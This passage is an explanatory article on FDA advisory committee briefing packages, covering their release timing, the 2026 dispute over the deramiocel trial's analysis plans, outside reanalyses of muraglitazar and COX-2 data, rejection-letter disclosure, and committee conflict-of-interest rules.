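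Two days is enough time to read a package. In a 2015 poll of 340 former drug committee members by 3D Communications, 30% reported spending four hours or less on the sponsor's and the FDA's documents combined. About a quarter read past the executive summary only for key sections or specific data. The poll is old, and the firm sells help with writing these documents, but the results suggest that a determined outsider could prepare about as thoroughly as some members.

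Two working days leaves little time for anything more ambitious. A statistician might want to compare the trial's protocol with the reported analyses, check both against the journal article and consult a colleague who knows the disease. A patient group might need to agree on a position. People with other jobs will struggle to do this in time, while investors can pay analysts to read a package as soon as it appears. BioPharm International (2026) reported that Capricor's shares fell sharply after the FDA released the briefing document for the July meeting.

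The timing is worst for people who want to speak at the meeting. Public Citizen pointed out in *Comments About Optimizing FDA's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees* (2024) that speakers often have to submit their slides on the day the documents come out, so they must prepare most of their testimony without knowing what the FDA's reviewers found. This reduces one of the main benefits of publishing the package before the decision. Public Citizen asked the FDA to post the documents five to seven full business days before each meeting.

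The FDA's timetable suggests that it could release briefing documents earlier. The agency sends both public versions for posting seven business days before the meeting, but they may not appear until five business days later. Staff need some of that time to prepare the files, but probably not all of it. In 2001, the agency posted a package on the safety of Cardura, a blood pressure drug, on May 15 for a meeting on May 24, an earlier release that Public Citizen noted with approval. That was an easier case, because the drug was already on sale and the meeting concerned a petition rather than a pending application.

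Posting briefing documents earlier would not take writing time away from sponsors or FDA staff, and the FDA would not have to revise its guidance, which sets two days as a minimum. Sponsors could reasonably object that public criticism of their product would go unanswered for a week while investors reacted to it, but they can reply before the meeting, as Capricor did by posting some of its slides on its investor website.

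## What one package showed: the cell therapy deramiocel in 2026

The July 2026 meeting on deramiocel is a good test of what the release rules make public, because the FDA and the therapy's maker, Capricor Therapeutics, had drawn opposite conclusions from the same trial. Capricor, a San Diego biotechnology company, makes deramiocel from the heart cells of deceased donors. Patients receive 150 million cells by infusion every three months.

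Deramiocel is meant to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that affects about 1 in 3,500 boys. Boys with the disease cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from damage. They usually stop walking by age 12 or 13 and then gradually lose the use of their arms, while their hearts weaken. Median life expectancy is about 30 years, and heart disease is the leading cause of death. The FDA has approved no treatment for this form of heart disease, so doctors use ordinary heart failure drugs.

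### The first rejection and the HOPE-3 trial

Capricor first applied for approval in December 2024. Its evidence came from HOPE-2, a trial designed for 84 patients that stopped enrolling at 20, and from a follow-up study in which all 13 participants received the drug. The FDA rejected the application on July 9, 2025, for lack of "substantial evidence of effectiveness," the legal standard for approval. The rejection letter also listed unresolved manufacturing questions, according to NeurologyLive (2026).

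A larger trial, HOPE-3, had finished its main phase three weeks earlier. Investigators had randomly assigned 54 patients to deramiocel and 52 to a placebo for a year, without telling patients or doctors who was getting which. The main outcome was the score on a test of arm and hand function, in which a clinician rates 22 tasks for a total of 0 to 42 points. The most important secondary outcome was ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out.

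In December 2025 Capricor announced that HOPE-3 had succeeded on both outcomes, according to BioSpace's *Capricor Heads Back to FDA With Pivotal Results for DMD Cardiomyopathy Therapy*. The company said deramiocel had slowed the loss of arm function by 54%. It had slowed the decline in ejection fraction by 91%, according to CGTLive's *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). The p-values were 0.029 and 0.041, respectively. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

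### Two documents and two results

The FDA (2026) briefing document has 53 pages. It opens with a summary and the draft questions for the committee, then covers the disease, the drug's regulatory history and the earlier trials. More than 20 pages are about whether deramiocel worked in HOPE-3, and less than one is about safety. Capricor's *Deramiocel Sponsor Briefing Document* (2026) has 98 pages, including about 30 on effectiveness and 10 on safety. It also includes quotations from patients and caregivers about what arm function means to them.

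Capricor wrote that HOPE-3 had met its prespecified goals. FDA staff wrote that it had missed them, and they used the word "pre-specified" too.

In the FDA's analysis, patients on placebo lost an average of 2.39 points of arm function over the year, and patients on deramiocel lost 1.73. The difference was 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 1.77 and a p-value of 0.24. That would be a slowing of about 28%, roughly half what Capricor had announced, but the data were also compatible with no benefit. Capricor had designed the trial to detect a difference of 1.5 points. Ejection fraction fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.95 percentage points on deramiocel and 0.91 on placebo.

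Allergic-type reactions were more common on deramiocel (22 of 53 patients) than on placebo (8 of 52), but serious adverse events were less common (one, against five on placebo).

Capricor's share price fell about 70% when the documents came out, from $19.83 at Friday's close to $5.87 at Monday's opening, according to Barrie (2026), in *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor's DMD cell therapy amid data dispute*.

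### Which analysis plan counts

The two results differ because the company and the FDA followed different versions of the statistical analysis plan, the document that specifies how a trial's data will be analyzed. Researchers write it early because different methods can give different answers from the same data, and someone who knows how the results are turning out could choose the method that favors the drug.

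FDA staff used version 1.1, dated July 19, 2022, about four weeks after the first patient's first visit. Several revisions followed while the trial was running. The last patient finished the blinded phase on June 18, 2025. Capricor wrote version 2.0 that September and version 3.0 on November 24, one day before it learned which patients had received the drug.

The later versions changed how Capricor measured both outcomes. In version 1.1, Capricor counted the points of arm function a patient lost, but in version 2.0 it counted the percentage lost. A one-point drop is a 2.5% loss for a patient who starts at 40 points and a 5% loss for one who starts at 20. Capricor said percentages suited a disease in which patients start at very different levels. FDA reviewers replied that the company had known about those differences when it designed the trial, and that nobody has established what a given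 percentage change means for patients.

For the heart, version 3.0 compared patients' ranks by change in ejection fraction instead of the changes themselves. The new method could use only patients with scans at both the start and the end, so it left out 23 of the 106. The original method would have counted six of those 23. The six included a placebo patient whose ejection fraction had risen by almost 10 points at six months and three deramiocel patients with large falls in ejection fraction.

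Capricor's results also depended on how it handled two placebo patients. One had a life-threatening allergic reaction at his first infusion and left the trial. Capricor gave him the worst score of any patient at each later visit. The other finished the trial with improved arm scores. Capricor attributed the improvement to a prohibited medicine and discarded his results from month six onward. Three deramiocel patients also left early, but their recorded reason was "withdrawal of consent," and Capricor assumed they would have done as well as those who stayed.

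FDA statisticians reran the trial under each plan, with and without Capricor's treatment of the two placebo patients. The table gives the p-values.

| Analysis | Arm function, all recorded data | Arm function, two patients handled Capricor's way | Ejection fraction, all recorded data | Ejection fraction, two patients handled Capricor's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 (July 2022) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
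| Version 2.0 (September 2025) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Version 3.0 (November 2025) | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Capricor's trial report (February 2026) | | 0.029 | | 0.041 |

Capricor needed both the new methods and its handling of the two patients to get a significant result. Under version 3.0, just removing the worst-score rule for the patient with the allergic reaction raised the p-value for arm function from 0.045 to 0.085.

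In Capricor's favor, the table also shows that the result for arm function was just significant when FDA staff applied version 3.0 as written. The heart result was significant only in Capricor's trial report, for which the company had added a term to the statistical model that was not in version 3.0.

At least one of the disputed rules was written before the last visit. The FDA's own timeline dates the worst-score rule to version 1.7, from December 2023, when patients were still being treated, and Capricor had sent that version to the agency. But the rule about prohibited medicines first appeared in version 3.0.

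### How two patients can change a result

In an invented example, 20 patients take a drug and 20 take a placebo. After a year, 15 patients on the drug and 9 on placebo have held steady, and the rest have got worse. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups.

| How the analyst counts patients (invented data) | Steady on drug | Steady on placebo | p-value |
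|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as recorded | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.11 |
| A steady placebo patient who left early counts as worse | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.054 |
| The analyst also removes a steady placebo patient who took a banned medicine | 15 of 20 | 7 of 19 | 0.025 |
| A steady drug patient who left early also counts as worse | 14 of 20 | 7 of 19 | 0.056 |

Two decisions about placebo patients change the trial's result from failure to success, and applying the early-leaver rule to one patient on the drug changes it back to failure. An analyst could defend any of these rules, but the danger is in choosing among them after seeing, or guessing, which ones help.

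Capricor's staff officially did not know who had received deramiocel when they wrote version 3.0. But the FDA's reviewers thought the staff might have been able to guess for some patients, because allergic reactions were so much more common on the drug. After the blinded year, everyone could take deramiocel, and 11 patients from the placebo group had an allergic reaction for the first time. Anyone who saw those records could infer that these patients had probably been on placebo. The package does not show that anyone at Capricor made that inference.

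### Capricor's reply

Capricor's main defense was that version 3.0 was the final plan, which it had completed before unblinding. In a statement two days before the meeting, Capricor (2026) called version 1.1 an unsigned, incomplete draft that had become obsolete when the trial added a second group of patients. Barrie reported that Linda Marbán, the chief executive, told the committee the FDA was like a professor grading an early draft that the student had never handed in.

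This criticism has some merit. The FDA lists versions 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 as submitted to it, but not 1.1. Its statisticians also had to adjust version 1.1 to account for the second group, who received cells from a new factory. They could have avoided much of the argument by using version 1.7, which Capricor had submitted a year and a half before the last visit. The FDA's tables have no result for that version. But handling both placebo patients in Capricor's way under version 1.1 gave a p-value of 0.11, so the choice of an early draft does not by itself explain the failure.

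Capricor also said that it had sent versions of the plan to the FDA, which had not objected at the time. Its briefing document includes the cover letter for version 2.0. Capricor sent that version only two months before unblinding and, according to the FDA, did not ask for comments. In *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, written for a law firm's blog, Gayatri Rao (2026) pointed out that the FDA does not have to approve these plans and has sometimes taken more than six months to comment on one. Rao still thought the return to version 1.1 seemed "draconian" for a rare and devastating disease.

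The argument about the FDA's silence is even weaker for version 3.0, which the agency received only after the trial was unblinded. When FDA staff ran the version the agency did receive that autumn, they found no significant result on either outcome.

Capricor also argued that the estimated benefit was consistent across the plans. The estimates for arm function all favored deramiocel, though by different amounts. Some estimates for ejection fraction showed no benefit or a slight disadvantage.

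### The vote and the decision

The committee met on July 29, a day before it considered Replimune's melanoma treatment. FDA staff asked it to vote on whether the HOPE-3 trial provided "substantial evidence of effectiveness of deramiocel for the treatment of cardiomyopathy in DMD" (heart muscle disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy). Three members voted yes and nine voted no, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Thank You for Raising Your Voices During the Deramiocel FDA Advisory Committee* (2026).

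Because of the voting question's wording, members voted on Capricor's weaker result and only discussed arm function, the trial's main outcome. Christopher Coffey, a biostatistician on the panel, found the arm-function data "a little more favorable" but was not convinced that the drug worked, BioPharma Dive reported. Several members called the results fragile, and Janet Wittes, another biostatistician, said they depended on "one or two people."

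*The Lancet* published the full trial just as the meeting started. According to BioPharma Dive, the paper showed that the heart result was not statistically significant, and Capricor had to clarify its earlier claim in a regulatory filing.

The FDA was due to decide by August 22. After the vote, Capricor submitted another year of data, from the period when every patient could take deramiocel, and asked the agency to approve the therapy for preserving arm function instead. The agency accepted the new material and moved the deadline to November 22, CGTLive reported.

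Capricor announced on November 20 that the FDA had rejected deramiocel again. The company said the FDA's letter cited a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness and other clinical deficiencies (pharmaphorum, *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy*, 2026). In a separate public statement, the FDA accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations," including breaches of the trial's blinding procedures and late changes to the analysis plan (Wu, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, 2026). Marbán said the company stood behind the integrity of its data. Capricor was still disputing the FDA's account of the rejection in early December (Corbit, *A Letter That Never Arrived*, 2026).

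### What outsiders could and could not see

Before the package came out, the public knew mainly that Capricor had announced a successful trial. The FDA's document showed how much that success depended on two patients and on methods the company adopted after the last visit. It also disclosed a private meeting in August 2025 at which Capricor asked to make ejection fraction the main outcome of HOPE-3. The blinded phase was already over, and the FDA refused.

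A careful reader could find other problems with the heart data. Two specialists were supposed to read every scan independently, but because of a technical fault, one supplied results for only 62 of 82 patients. Capricor then used the other specialist's readings alone. Where both had read the scans, their results differed by about 3 percentage points on average, three times the decline the trial was meant to measure. The heart's main chamber had also become larger in patients on deramiocel than in those on placebo. Some committee members raised this possible sign of worsening disease.

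Readers could also check some of the FDA's work. Its reviewers wrote that they saw no treatment effect on the remaining secondary outcomes, but their table lists a p-value of 0.048 in favor of deramiocel for elbow function. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be chance. Elsewhere, the text and the table give different figures for the same subgroup of patients.

Like any briefing package, the July package contained no patient-level data. It only summarized the analysis plans, and it did not explain why three deramiocel patients had withdrawn consent, which the FDA did not know either. The committee never reviewed the extra year of data or the request for approval based on arm function, so the package does not cover the application that the FDA finally rejected.

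The inspection of Capricor was also unfinished when FDA staff wrote their document. They reported a preliminary finding that the company had moved the statistical work in-house in October 2023, although its blinding plan assigned the analysis plan to an outside contractor. Readers in July knew about one of the departures from the blinding plan, but they had no inspection report for judging the much more serious accusation the FDA made in November.

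## How briefing packages compare with other public records of a drug

By December 2026, the public could read about deramiocel in press releases, two rejection letters, a journal article and a briefing package. Few drugs have so many public records. The table compares the six main kinds of record on five questions that matter when checking a company's claims.

| Record | Out before the decision? | Covers products that fail? | Contains the FDA's own analysis? | Includes unpublished trials? | Can an outsider recompute a result? |
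|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing package | Yes | Yes, if a committee meets | Yes | Yes | In part, from summary figures |
| Sponsor's press release | Often | If the sponsor chooses | No | Yes, but usually only the main results | Rarely |
| Journal article | Sometimes | If the investigators publish | No | No | In part, from summary figures |
| Label | No | No | Only in wording agreed with the sponsor | Sometimes | Rarely |
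| Review documents | No | Rarely | Yes, in the most detail | Yes | In part, from summary figures |
| Complete response letter | No | If the FDA posts it | Mainly its conclusions | Sometimes | Rarely |

When a committee meets, the briefing package is the only record that passes the first four tests. Press releases and journal articles can also appear before the decision, but they come from the sponsor or the trial's investigators.

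None of the six records includes a full set of patient data, so outsiders can recompute only some results. If a document gives the number of patients and events in each group, a reader can calculate a relative risk and its margin of error, or combine several trials. But the reader can't change the definition of an outcome or the rules for patients who dropped out, which is why outsiders could not reanalyze the deramiocel trial under each analysis plan. A journal article allows the same kind of calculation as a briefing document, but only for the trials and outcomes its authors chose to report.

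Selective publication can badly distort the evidence about a drug. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical literature. Of these trials, 23 were unpublished. Among the published trials, 94% appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

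That study used review documents. Nobody appears to have systematically compared briefing documents with journal articles, so the evidence that briefing packages contain extra information comes from individual cases.

### When the FDA has to publish its reviews

Review documents are the closest alternative to the briefing package, and in most respects they are better. They cover every part of the application and include the reasons for the decision, but they are published later.

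Congress set the deadlines for posting FDA reviews in 2007, in section 355(l) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. When the FDA approves a drug or biologic with an active ingredient it has not approved before, it must post its reviews and related documents within 30 days. For other products, the 30 days start only when the agency receives a third FOIA request for the documents. After any approval, the FDA must post the summary review within 48 hours unless it needs redaction. This summary covers the conclusions of each scientific discipline and any disagreements with the sponsor or within the review team.

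All of these deadlines start at approval or apply only after it, so doctors may already be prescribing a drug when outsiders first read the reviewers' doubts about it. If the FDA rejects a drug and never later approves it, the law sets no date for posting the reviews.

### What rejection letters contain

Complete response letters partly cover the drugs that review documents miss. In each letter, the FDA describes the specific deficiencies it found in the application and may recommend steps toward approval, according to FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the introduction to its public database. The deficiencies may concern the drug's safety or effectiveness, the factory, or, for some products, whether a copy behaves in the body like the original. Because a letter lists problems, it doesn't give a full account of the trials and may contain little about what went well.

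Even so, the letters are far more informative than companies' public statements about them. FDA researchers found in a 2015 analysis that sponsors left out 85% of the agency's safety and effectiveness concerns when they announced a rejection. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) gives more figures that appear to come from the same analysis, although the magazine attributes them to letters released in 2025. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and only 59% of these had a press release that acknowledged the request. In seven letters, the agency raised a higher death rate among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this in its press release.

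The FDA began publishing complete response letters in bulk on July 10, 2025, with more than 200 from 2020 to 2024, most of them already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The September batch was a bigger change because its letters concerned pending or withdrawn applications. The public had never before had access to such letters (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*).

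### Redactions and the 2026 pause

The FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details from the letters but leaves in the company's name, according to RAPS. The amount removed varies by letter, and BioPharma Dive found that at least a few in the first batch were missing large portions of text.

These are much the same grounds as for a briefing package, but sponsors have less say over the letters. Capricor, for example, complained that the FDA had published the company's first rejection letter without warning.

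In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned the FDA to give companies a more meaningful role in the process. The firm argued that the agency had failed to redact confidential material in some letters, including those to Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, said that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violated the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (Eglovitch, 2026, in *Expert*).

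The FDA's authority to publish comes from FOIA, the drug statute and its disclosure regulations. But the agency has proposed a rule that would end the longstanding presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and Makary asked Congress for explicit power to release the letters. Both steps suggest the agency saw some legal risk in relying on the current rules.

In April, the FDA stopped releasing rejection letters as it issued them, which the Department of Health and Human Services later called a temporary pause. As of July, the newest letter in the database was the April 22 rejection of AbbVie's botulinum toxin. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the agency had rejected a gout treatment from Sobi in late June without posting the letter.

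In October the FDA put rejection letters first in its transparency plan, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). The disclosures still appeared to be on hold on November 12, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reported that the FDA then quickly posted two letters from later that month. One was Capricor's second rejection, and the other was to Summit Therapeutics about the lung cancer drug ivonescimab.

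Two letters about closely watched drugs don't establish that routine publication has resumed. The weakness of a voluntary policy is that officials can publish the letters that support their side of a dispute and withhold others. There is no evidence that the FDA chose these two for that reason, but outsiders can't rule it out. The FDA has much less discretion over briefing packages, because FACA requires it to publish them once it has called a meeting.

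A fixed deadline would help. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, and colleagues recommended one in a 2026 paper, along with common standards for redaction, according to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). They also proposed that the FDA write a short, neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable. To meet objections like Covington's, sponsors could give the page and line of each passage they consider secret and explain why, and the FDA would make the final decision.

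When the European Medicines Agency refuses a drug or a company withdraws its application, the agency usually publishes an assessment or a set of questions and answers. Because the agency writes these documents for the public, they are easier to read than the FDA's letters but less raw.

### Muraglitazar: the vote

The strongest evidence for publishing briefing packages before a decision comes from muraglitazar, a pill for type 2 diabetes that Bristol-Myers Squibb and Merck planned to sell as Pargluva. It was the first to combine the actions of two types of drug already on the market, one acting on receptors involved mainly in controlling blood sugar and the other on receptors involved mainly in controlling blood fats.

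The FDA posted the briefing documents for muraglitazar on September 8, 2005, one day before its endocrine and metabolic committee met. The members voted eight to one to recommend approving the drug for controlling blood sugar. They supported using it alone or with metformin, the standard first treatment, but not with sulfonylureas, an older class of drugs, according to the medical news site MDedge.

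The committee had heard about deaths in the trials before it voted. Public Citizen's *Testimony on Diabetes Drug Muraglitazar (Pargluva)* gave the death rate as 0.59% on muraglitazar, against 0.24% on pioglitazone, an approved diabetes drug, and 0.17% on placebo. In a later letter to the FDA, the group wrote that it had taken its information from the agency's briefing documents and that about half of the deaths on muraglitazar had cardiovascular causes. It argued that the trials were too short, and had not been designed, to show whether the drug prevented long-term damage from diabetes.

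### Muraglitazar: the reanalysis

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, opened the documents as soon as they appeared. He told HealthDay that he saw "a very strong signal for excess cardiovascular events" and set aside everything else to write it up. He wrote the paper with Eric Topol, another cardiologist, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician. The medical journal *JAMA* published it online on October 20, six weeks after the FDA posted the documents.

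The three researchers combined five trials lasting 24 to 104 weeks. They compared patients on muraglitazar with patients on placebo or pioglitazone, including only the two muraglitazar doses that the companies wanted to sell. The relative risk in the table is the risk on muraglitazar divided by the risk in the comparison group, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Muraglitazar (2,374 patients) | Comparison group (1,351 patients) | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
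|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack or stroke | 35 (1.47%) | 9 (0.67%) | 2.23 | 1.07 to 4.66 |
| Any of these, heart failure or a mini-stroke | 50 (2.11%) | 11 (0.81%) | 2.62 | 1.36 to 5.05 |
| Heart failure alone | 13 (0.55%) | 1 (0.07%) | 7.43 | 0.97 to 56.8 |

Anyone can check the first row. On muraglitazar, 35 patients had an event (death, heart attack or stroke) and 2,339 did not, so the odds were 35 ÷ 2,339, or 0.01496. In the comparison group they were 9 ÷ 1,342, or 0.00671. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.23. The ratio of risks is 2.21, which is close because events were rare. Muraglitazar patients had about eight more events per 1,000 people than the comparison group.

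The result in the first row is also fragile. With one more event in the comparison group, the confidence interval would have run from 0.99 to 4.07, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The broader outcome in the second row was less fragile, since it would have taken six more events in the comparison group for its interval to include 1. The estimated risks of death, heart attack and stroke were each more than twice as high on muraglitazar, but none of those differences was statistically significant by itself.

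The companies based their case on how long patients had taken each drug. If 10 of 1,000 patients die over two years and 3 of 500 die over six months, the first group has a higher percentage of deaths (1% against 0.6%) but a lower yearly rate (5 against 12 per 1,000). A Dr. Belder, who defended the companies' analysis, said there were 2.6 cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patient-years on muraglitazar and 3 on placebo, which reversed the apparent excess on muraglitazar.

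This was a reasonable point, since simple percentages ignore the length of treatment. But James Brophy, a physician at McGill University who wrote the editorial in *JAMA*, objected that the companies' figures included 495 patients on doses too low to be effective. None of them had had a cardiovascular event, so including them lowered the apparent risk, according to MDedge's *Fate of Dual-Action Diabetes Drug in Limbo*. Brophy also contrasted the new results with the companies' presentation to the FDA, which had shown no significant excess of death or cardiovascular problems, the Sun Journal reported.

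Both analyses included too few events to establish how dangerous the drug was. Nissen, Wolski and Topol concluded that the FDA should not approve it until a trial designed to measure cardiovascular events had shown it was safe.

### Muraglitazar: the outcome

The FDA did not immediately follow its committee's advice. On October 18 it sent the companies an "approvable letter," a forerunner of today's complete response letter, asking for more cardiovascular data, according to *Study raises alarm about potential new diabetes drug's safety* (2005). Bristol-Myers Squibb gave up on muraglitazar in May 2006, and the drug never reached the market.

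The FDA sent its letter two days before the *JAMA* paper appeared, so the paper may not have been what stopped the drug. FDA reviewers had the full data and may have reached the same conclusion themselves, though they may also have known that the paper was coming. The paper did make it much harder for the FDA to accept a weak answer to its request, but nobody can say whether the agency would otherwise have accepted one.

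The case is better evidence about timing. Three outsiders used a public briefing package to identify a plausible danger while the FDA was still deciding, after eight of nine committee members had backed the drug. Review documents would have come out too late for this, and the FDA did not publish the approvable letter.

### The 2001 analysis of COX-2 painkillers

Nissen and Topol had used committee documents in a similar way four years earlier, for drugs already on sale. COX-2 inhibitors are painkillers that companies developed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. The two leading brands, rofecoxib (Vioxx) and celecoxib (Celebrex), had US sales of more than $3 billion by October 2000. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) combined published trials with material from an FDA committee meeting that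 February, including cardiovascular results that had not yet appeared in full in a journal.

The clearest warning came from VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious events caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38. A similar trial found no significant difference in such events between celecoxib and older painkillers.

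VIGOR had no placebo group, so rofecoxib might have caused clots or naproxen might have prevented them, as aspirin does. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to tell which by comparing VIGOR with the placebo groups of four aspirin trials. The yearly rate of heart attacks was 0.74% on rofecoxib and 0.52% on placebo. This was much weaker evidence than a comparison within one trial, because the patients came from different trials and rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack. The three researchers acknowledged this and called for more trials.

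*COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Disease*, a commentary on the paper, however, concluded that the risk was probably no greater than with most older painkillers and that doctors had no reason to change what they prescribed. Vioxx left the market in September 2004 because of its cardiac toxicity, as Public Citizen's *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib* recounts. By then, the public had had access to a serious warning for more than three years.

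Berman (2021), writing for the Food and Drug Law Institute, argues that a careful editor should have caught critical defects in the journal article on VIGOR, and that the FDA's committee "sidestepped its responsibility" to acknowledge the cardiovascular risk. Berman is judging in hindsight, but the muraglitazar committee also had the relevant figures and gave them less weight than outside cardiologists did. In both cases, publishing the documents let people with different expertise check the committee's work.

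### How much these cases can prove

Nissen and Topol worked on both analyses, which concerned heart risks in drugs for other conditions. Heart attacks and deaths are easy to count and combine across trials, but a misleading pain score or a biased choice of patients would be harder to find from summary tables. The two cases are also well known because the researchers found something. Nobody has counted how often outsiders study a briefing package and find nothing, or raise a false alarm.

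Most drugs never get a briefing package, and meetings have become rarer. Public Citizen counted 38 meetings of all FDA advisory committees in 2024, but only 11 between January and early November 2025. A drug that no committee reviews could easily pose a danger like muraglitazar's.

Even when there is a package, the sponsor and FDA staff choose which results to summarize. Nissen's group could reanalyze the muraglitazar data because the documents gave cardiovascular events for each treatment arm. If both documents had reported only blood sugar and common side effects, they would have had no cardiovascular events to count. FDA reviewers can add unfavorable results from the dossier that the sponsor left out, but only if they have noticed them and think the committee should hear about them.

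## Who sits on a committee, and the conflict-of-interest rules

The muraglitazar committee met without a cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest, according to Lurie and colleagues (2006) in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. This absence may have led the committee to give heart risks less weight than outside cardiologists did. Conflict-of-interest rules can therefore exclude the person most likely to spot a problem in the briefing package.

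### The seats

Most FDA committees draw on five kinds of participants.

| Seat | Who fills it | Votes? | Covered by the law on financial conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing member | A physician, statistician or other scientist, usually for a term of up to four years | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary voting member | A specialist whom the FDA adds for one meeting | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer representative | Someone who speaks for the general public | Usually | Yes |
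| Patient representative | A patient or caregiver who knows the disease | Usually | Yes |
| Industry representative | Usually a company employee, who speaks for the industry as a whole | No | No |

The FDA has a lot of influence over who votes because it picks temporary members after it knows which product the committee will consider. Lurie and colleagues found at least one temporary member at 86% of the 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. The median meeting had nine standing members and four temporary ones.

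The law requires a consumer representative on drug committees, and the FDA has appointed patient representatives since 1991. Of 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, 233 had a patient representative and 224 had a consumer representative (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*).

### The criminal statute and waivers

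Outside experts who vote become "special government employees," part-time federal workers who keep their ordinary jobs. They are therefore subject to title 18, section 208, of the U.S. Code, a criminal law that bars federal employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. The ban also covers the interests of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer, and of any organization with which the member is negotiating for a job. Regulations exempt some interests, such as diversified mutual funds and small holdings of publicly traded shares.

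Before each meeting, members list their investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and patents on the confidential Form FDA 3410. FDA staff compare the answers with the companies the meeting could affect, including the sponsor's competitors. A member with a conflict can sell the investment, skip the meeting or ask for a waiver.

*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a 2006 review of conflict policies, quotes two tests the FDA has applied for a waiver. One is whether the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the integrity of the member's work. The other, which the statute provides specifically for outside members of advisory committees, is whether the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Officials consider the type of interest, who holds it and its value.

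These tests leave officials a lot of discretion. In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded only people with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, or more than 15% of their net worth, according to Lurie and colleagues. It could grant waivers for smaller investments.

### The cap on waivers and its repeal

Congress tightened the rules in 2007, allowing waivers only when a committee needed the member's "essential expertise." It also told the FDA to reduce the rate of waivers each year, to no more than three-quarters of its 2007 level by fiscal year 2012.

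In August 2008, the FDA issued guidance that set its own ceiling. Members with more than $50,000 in combined financial interests in the affected companies would generally not take part, regardless of how much the committee needed them.

Congress repealed the cap on waivers and the separate "essential expertise" test in 2012, after complaints that the rules made it hard to fill seats. Section 208 and its tests still applied. The FDA did not have to grant more waivers after the repeal and could keep its own, stricter policy.

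### The appearance of bias

A separate federal ethics rule, known as Section 502, covers "appearance issues," which are ties that are not financial conflicts under the criminal statute but could still raise doubts about a member's impartiality. Officials ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would have those doubts. If so, they can still authorize the member to take part when the government's interest in the member's participation outweighs the concern.

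Past consulting is a typical appearance issue. A consultant who has been paid in full may have no financial interest left in the company's success, but Section 502 covers the relationship for a year after the work ends. Kanter and Mankowitz report that, in a 2016 draft guidance, the FDA also counted active participation in an organization with financial ties to the sponsor as an appearance issue.

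### What the FDA tells the public

When the FDA grants a waiver for a financial conflict, it must post the type, nature and size of the interest on its website, along with its reasons. The normal deadline is 15 days before the meeting.

Before 2002, an official typically announced at the start of an FDA advisory committee meeting that a member had a conflict-of-interest waiver but gave no details. A draft guidance that year told members at meetings on specific products to disclose the type of conflict, its value in a dollar range and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance soon reached at least 94% on each of these points. But the guidance did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts for which they named one fell from 54% to 1%.

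In 2010 the FDA proposed naming the company in each waiver disclosure, and it adopted the change in 2012. It had asked whether this would deter people from serving, and no commenter thought it would.

The FDA has never posted an appearance authorization, although it issues them at 27% of meetings, according to an earlier study that Kanter and Mankowitz cite. GAO reviewed the FDA's opioid committees and found recusals and a waiver. It reported that the agency had not shared how it determines certain conflicts and appearance issues, and in March 2026 it called for more transparency about these decisions. The public can therefore read the general rules but may not be able to tell how officials applied them.

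### The 2025 directive on industry employees

In April 2025 Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a directive restricting employees of FDA-regulated companies, such as drugmakers, from serving as official committee members. The FDA said their membership represented "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans."

The directive still allows companies' employees to attend meetings, present their views and hold a representative's seat where a statute requires one. The FDA can also make an exception when only an industry employee has the necessary expertise. On drug committees, the industry representative had no vote even before the directive. The directive did not address academics who consult for companies or own shares in them.

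### One member's interests, step by step

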